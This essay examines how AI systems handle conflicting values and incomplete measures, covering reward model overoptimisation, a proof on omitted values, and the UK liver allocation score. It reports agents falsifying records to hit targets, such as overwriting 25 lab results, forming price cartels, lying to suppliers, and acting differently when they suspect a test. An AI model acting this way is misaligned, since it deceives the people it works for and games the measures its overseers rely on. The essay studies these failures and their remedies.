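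A system that learns from people's answers could ask fewer questions, but it might apply a preference too widely. A committee that prefers an experienced candidate to a creative one for a particular post has not agreed to prefer experience every time. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities directly, in text and through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their individual choices. The committee could explain that experience mattered because the new employee would work alone, and the system could apply that reason only to similar posts.

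Sometimes an AI system has no time to ask a person, and Wang gives self-driving cars, automated trading, and some uses in healthcare and war as examples. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres each second, so it travels about 140 metres while a passenger takes five seconds to understand and answer a question. Stopping to wait for the answer can also be dangerous in traffic.

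Asking for instructions is clearly too slow when waiting would be worse on every value than choosing immediately. A driver who could swerve left or right to avoid an obstacle may put different people at risk in each direction, but hitting the obstacle while waiting for instructions may be worse for all of them. Waiting is then a dominated option, and the driver can rule it out without ranking the other two. In less extreme cases, such as when a patient's condition is slowly getting worse, doctors have to weigh the harm of delay against the benefit of consulting the patient or family.

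People can still take part by setting the rule in advance. According to Wang, engineers usually choose a self-driving car's weights for safety, comfort and progress by testing how well it drives, and nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risks. A public body could examine that question before the cars are on the road, as transplant committees do before an organ becomes available. The car would then apply the rule in a fraction of a second, and people could review the results later.

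When nobody has set a rule for choosing between the remaining options, the system can pick one at random. Wang notes that this is quick, uses few resources and may be fairer than a fixed preference. Random choice would be reasonable for two equally urgent repair jobs, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an unconscious patient should have a risky operation when a relative who knows the patient's wishes could arrive in time.

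### Estimating what people would agree to

Some choices affect too many people for an AI system to ask them all. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach under suitable conditions. *Contractualism* is the view that right conduct depends on what people could agree to. Since working out such an agreement takes time and effort, the system would use quicker methods when these are accurate enough, as people use rules of thumb when they have little time.

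Suppose an AI system manages the queue at a clinic, where patients normally see the doctor in order of arrival. One patient needs only a signature, which takes ten seconds. The system could follow the usual rule or estimate whether the people waiting would object to an exception. Most probably wouldn't, since each would want the same treatment another day. If someone asked to go first for a half-hour appointment, the system would need to consider how urgent the appointment was and how much everyone else would lose by waiting. In ordinary cases, it could apply the queue rule without this reasoning.

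Estimating what the people affected would accept suits shared decisions better than following a single user's preferences, because it considers people who are not giving the system instructions. It is also faster than asking everyone. The main risk is that the estimate is wrong. A model that favours worker safety whenever it conflicts with environmental protection might predict that everyone else would agree, and the people affected could not correct it unless someone consulted them. Developers could check the predictions by asking a sample of those people, particularly before the system handles a new kind of case.

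The designer must also decide who counts as an affected party and what conditions make an agreement fair. A patient in severe pain might accept almost any terms to see a doctor sooner, so their consent would not show that the terms were fair. More than one agreement may also be acceptable to everyone. A town could divide road repairs by the number of residents in each district or by the condition of the roads, and reasonable residents might accept either. An AI system could rule out plans that neglect one district entirely, but it would still need a vote, an established rule or a random draw to choose between these two methods.

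A personal decision may involve no one else whose agreement would settle it. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can help a person commit to one of two options on a par, but cannot make one the rational choice unless the person's values already do. A model could help the job-seeker describe an ordinary week as a teacher and as a surgeon, and notice which reasons they keep returning to. If they still rank neither job above the other, the model can explain the remaining trade-off and leave the decision to them.

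## Checking for harm from optimising an incomplete measure

A *proxy measure* is a quantity that people optimise in place of what they care about, usually because it is easier to measure. If the measure leaves out some of the values at stake, optimising it can help at first and then do harm.

Suppose a school has up to ten hours a week for extra lessons. It teaches *a* hours of maths and *b* hours of music, and the true value of the lessons is √a + √b, so each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. Inspectors measure only the maths. The school starts with two hours of each and leaves the other six unused.

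| Hours of maths (measured) | Hours of music (not measured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to eight hours, the extra maths only fills unused time. After that, each hour of maths replaces an hour of music. The last swap gains 0.16 from maths and loses 1 from music, but the measure still rises.

The school still ends up better off, with a value of 3.16 compared with 2.83 at the start. A school that already taught five hours of each, the best possible split with a value of 4.47, would lose value from the first swap. Optimising an incomplete measure is therefore most useful where there is waste to remove, and it does the most harm where people already balance their values well.

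### A theorem about omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the loss can be far worse than the school's. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and an AI system optimises a measure that includes only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

- People always want more of every attribute, and the measure rises with each attribute it includes.
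- Resources are limited, and reducing any attribute frees resources for the others.
- The measure never changes, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of true value, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.

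Under these assumptions, optimising any incomplete measure, by any method, will eventually bring true value down to or below any given level.

The proof considers the state that scores highest on the measure among those whose true value reaches the named level. The system can exceed that score by moving a little from an omitted attribute to a measured one. Any state with a higher score must have a true value below the named level.

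Music cannot fall below zero hours, so the school's loss cannot exceed 3.16. Debt can grow much further before it reaches a limit. If each extra unit of debt does twice as much harm as the one before, ten units do 1,023 times as much harm as the first alone, while the things the debt pays for add less and less benefit.

Several of the assumptions often fail in practice. Organisations revise their measures, and they run out of time or money long before they reach the highest possible score. Laws and contracts set minimum levels for some omitted values. Cutting an omitted value may also lower the measure. For example, if music lessons kept pupils from dropping out, a school that cut the lessons might see its maths results fall. The theorem is therefore a warning about leaving a powerful system alone to optimise one fixed measure, but it does not show how soon the harm begins.

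A measure can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a small reward for reaching an intermediate step and a large one for reaching the real goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long period without reward, so the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step permanently.

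### Experiments on over-optimisation

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as proxies. They then either trained a language model to score well on a proxy, or had it write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

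With both methods, the true score rose and then fell. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

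Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Later work found the same pattern in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), correcting for a bias towards long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far developers can safely optimise a proxy, given the data used to train it. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people. The largest gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and their theory suggests that the useful distance d grows at the same rate. Ignoring constants,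 going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise both by only about 40%.

This pattern fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to the data. For the smallest proxy, though, it fitted barely better than a plain logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

In these experiments, the proxy imperfectly estimates a score that the training data reflects, so more comparisons make the proxy more accurate. More comparisons would not help with a value that never affects them. If raters judge medical advice only by how clear and confident it sounds, a million more ratings will not make the reward model better at distinguishing safe advice from unsafe advice.

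### AI agents with performance targets

An AI agent may know about a value that its target omits and still neglect it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated work tasks in which an agent has a performance target and explicit ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has a daily target of 50 eligible patients. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, because the other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 decided that these 25 results were probably typing errors and overwrote them all.

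Each task came in two versions. One required the agent to reach the target, while the other only mentioned that reaching it would be desirable. A panel of other AI models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken the rules. The benchmark's 2026 revision covers 12 models, including these:

| Model | Violations when the target was desirable | Violations when the target was required |
|---|---|---|
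| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Newer models were not reliably safer than earlier versions. The violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of the violations. When GPT-5.5 later judged its own 17 violating runs, it rated 14 of them unethical.

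Small changes in context greatly affected how often agents broke the rules. In two tasks, agents had to check whether experimental data met statistical thresholds and then write a report. Across all the models, 66.7% of runs broke the rules when the report was for a journal, compared with 4.5% when it was for a government grant.

These rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents misbehave, because Li and colleagues designed the tasks to create conflicts and deliberately left loopholes in some of them. No human checked the AI judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7's observed failure rate was zero, but its true rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 9%. All the models tested are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

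In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, so honest dealing with customers and suppliers counts only if it affects that balance.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, formed price cartels, lied about refunds or used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often, but it earned less. The bad behaviour returned in the later Claude Fable 5, which, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, lied to a supplier about a rival offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

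In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record for the solo version, with an average balance of $11,182, according to TechFeed. It came second in a competition against two other models, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

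An agent may behave differently in a business game than in a real business. Before fixing prices, Opus 4.8 reasoned that coordination was "allowed in this sim". It might have refused if it had believed that real customers would pay more. But an agent that suspects a test may instead behave better than it would in real work.

Opus 4.7 broke no rules in the 80 runs by Li and colleagues, where the prompts spelled out the constraints, but it behaved deceptively in the other test, where its task was to make money. A clean record on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a job with a different target, especially if nobody has stated the constraints.

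### The UK score for donor livers

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for offering livers in March 2018. A formula with 28 inputs predicts how long each patient would survive with the available liver and how long they would survive without a transplant. The difference is the patient's *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the organisation expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

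The score counts survival only over the next five years, because longer records were not readily available when the developers built it. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older one 14. But within the five years the score counts, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one gains 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

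Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned about this in 2015. They add that most kinds of patient are expected to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The post-transplant part of the score therefore barely distinguishes between patients, and the ranking depends mostly on how soon each would die without a new liver. Urgency is a good reason to put someone first, but it is only one of the scheme's two aims.

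The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the decisions were difficult and that the system was saving lives.

Patients with liver cancer were at a disadvantage for a different reason. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with liver disease. This lowered their chance of being offered a liver, because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, real patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant.

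A reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues cites a defence by other doctors, who say that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and that their cancer often returns after an early transplant. These points may justify giving some of them lower priority, but they do not explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical record should lengthen predicted survival.

The score also omits quality of life. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a patient whose constant itching made sleep almost impossible, and another who had planned suicide after years on the list. Neither kind of suffering raises the score unless it also changes predicted survival.

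Evidence that the scheme met its own aims is mixed. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies showing that it saved more lives than the system it replaced. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and one-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

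NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer. It had run simulations in which the new estimates put more cancer patients first in line. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

A formal review then proposed larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft in September 2025, lists recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life, introduce appeals and let people calculate their own scores. The review has since moved into implementation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*. This may take time. PSC Support says some adjustments agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

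### Comparing the remedies

**Adding the missing values** addresses the cause directly, but it can be slow and brings the usual problems of setting weights. PSC Support accepts that few validated ways exist to measure quality of life for these patients. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting for quality of life can also lower the priority of disabled people. If the new measure is still incomplete, optimising it hard enough can do harm too.

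The school could instead require two hours of music. Every gain in maths would then be real, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove for any system that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. But the school would have to know everything that needs protection. The requirement would also hold the school at a value of 4.24, even though another hour of music would by then add 0.32 and another hour of maths only 0.17.

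Inspectors who noticed this could start measuring music. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly switching the measure to whatever matters most at the time improves true value, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

**Quantilisers** limit how strongly a system optimises the measure. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a competent person might choose, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction instead of taking the highest-scoring one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on quantilisers among proposals to limit optimisation power.

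Suppose one of 1,000 plans gets the highest score by falsifying records. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 100 plans, so it picks the dishonest one 1% of the time. In general, drawing from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the full set.

This protection depends on harmful plans being rare to begin with. If 50 of the 1,000 plans involve falsification and all score well, the quantiliser chooses one of them half the time. The quantiliser also offers little protection if nearly every high-scoring plan neglects the same value, as cutting music does for the school. Even at a 1% risk per choice, a system making 100 choices a day would falsify records about once a day.

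**Satisficing objectives**, based on Simon's idea of satisficing, set a standard for the system to reach and give no credit for exceeding it. If eight hours of maths is enough, cutting music to add more maths would not raise the school's score. But a plan with ten hours of maths and no music would also meet the standard, so the system needs some other reason to avoid it. A standard that is too high can be worse than none. The clinical-trial agent had a fixed target of 50 patients but could not find that many honestly.

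**Stopping early** means ending the optimisation while it is still improving the true score. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true score attainable at a given distance from that behaviour. The right moment to stop is hard to find because the proxy keeps rising after the true score has peaked. Stopping early also cannot correct the direction of the optimisation, so even if the school stops at eight hours of maths, the best point on its path, it never reaches the five-five split.

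**Tracking other measures** means watching outcomes that nobody is trying to optimise, such as how many pupils still play an instrument. These measures become much less useful as a check if managers start rewarding people for them. They can reveal only the kinds of harm someone has thought to look for.

| Remedy | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing values | Time, new data and disputes over weights | Complaints about outcomes that the new measure still omits |
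| Quantiliser | Lower scores, and the work of assembling ordinary plans | Harmful plans are common in a sample of the top-scoring group |
| Satisficing objective | Lost gains above the standard | Results cluster just above the standard, or someone has edited the underlying records |
| Stop early | Regular independent checks, and some lost gains | The measure keeps rising while the independent checks level off or fall |
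| Track other measures | Data collection, and staff with the power to act | Tracked outcomes get worse and nobody responds |

Tracking the omitted values usually has to come first, because people need that evidence to decide when to stop or what to add. Averages are not enough, since the liver scheme's overall death and survival figures could not show that younger patients were waiting longer or that cancer patients were missing out. A reviewer should ask for results by group and check a sample of individual decisions against the original records. In the clinical-trial task, such a check would have found 25 laboratory results that changed just before the invitations went out.
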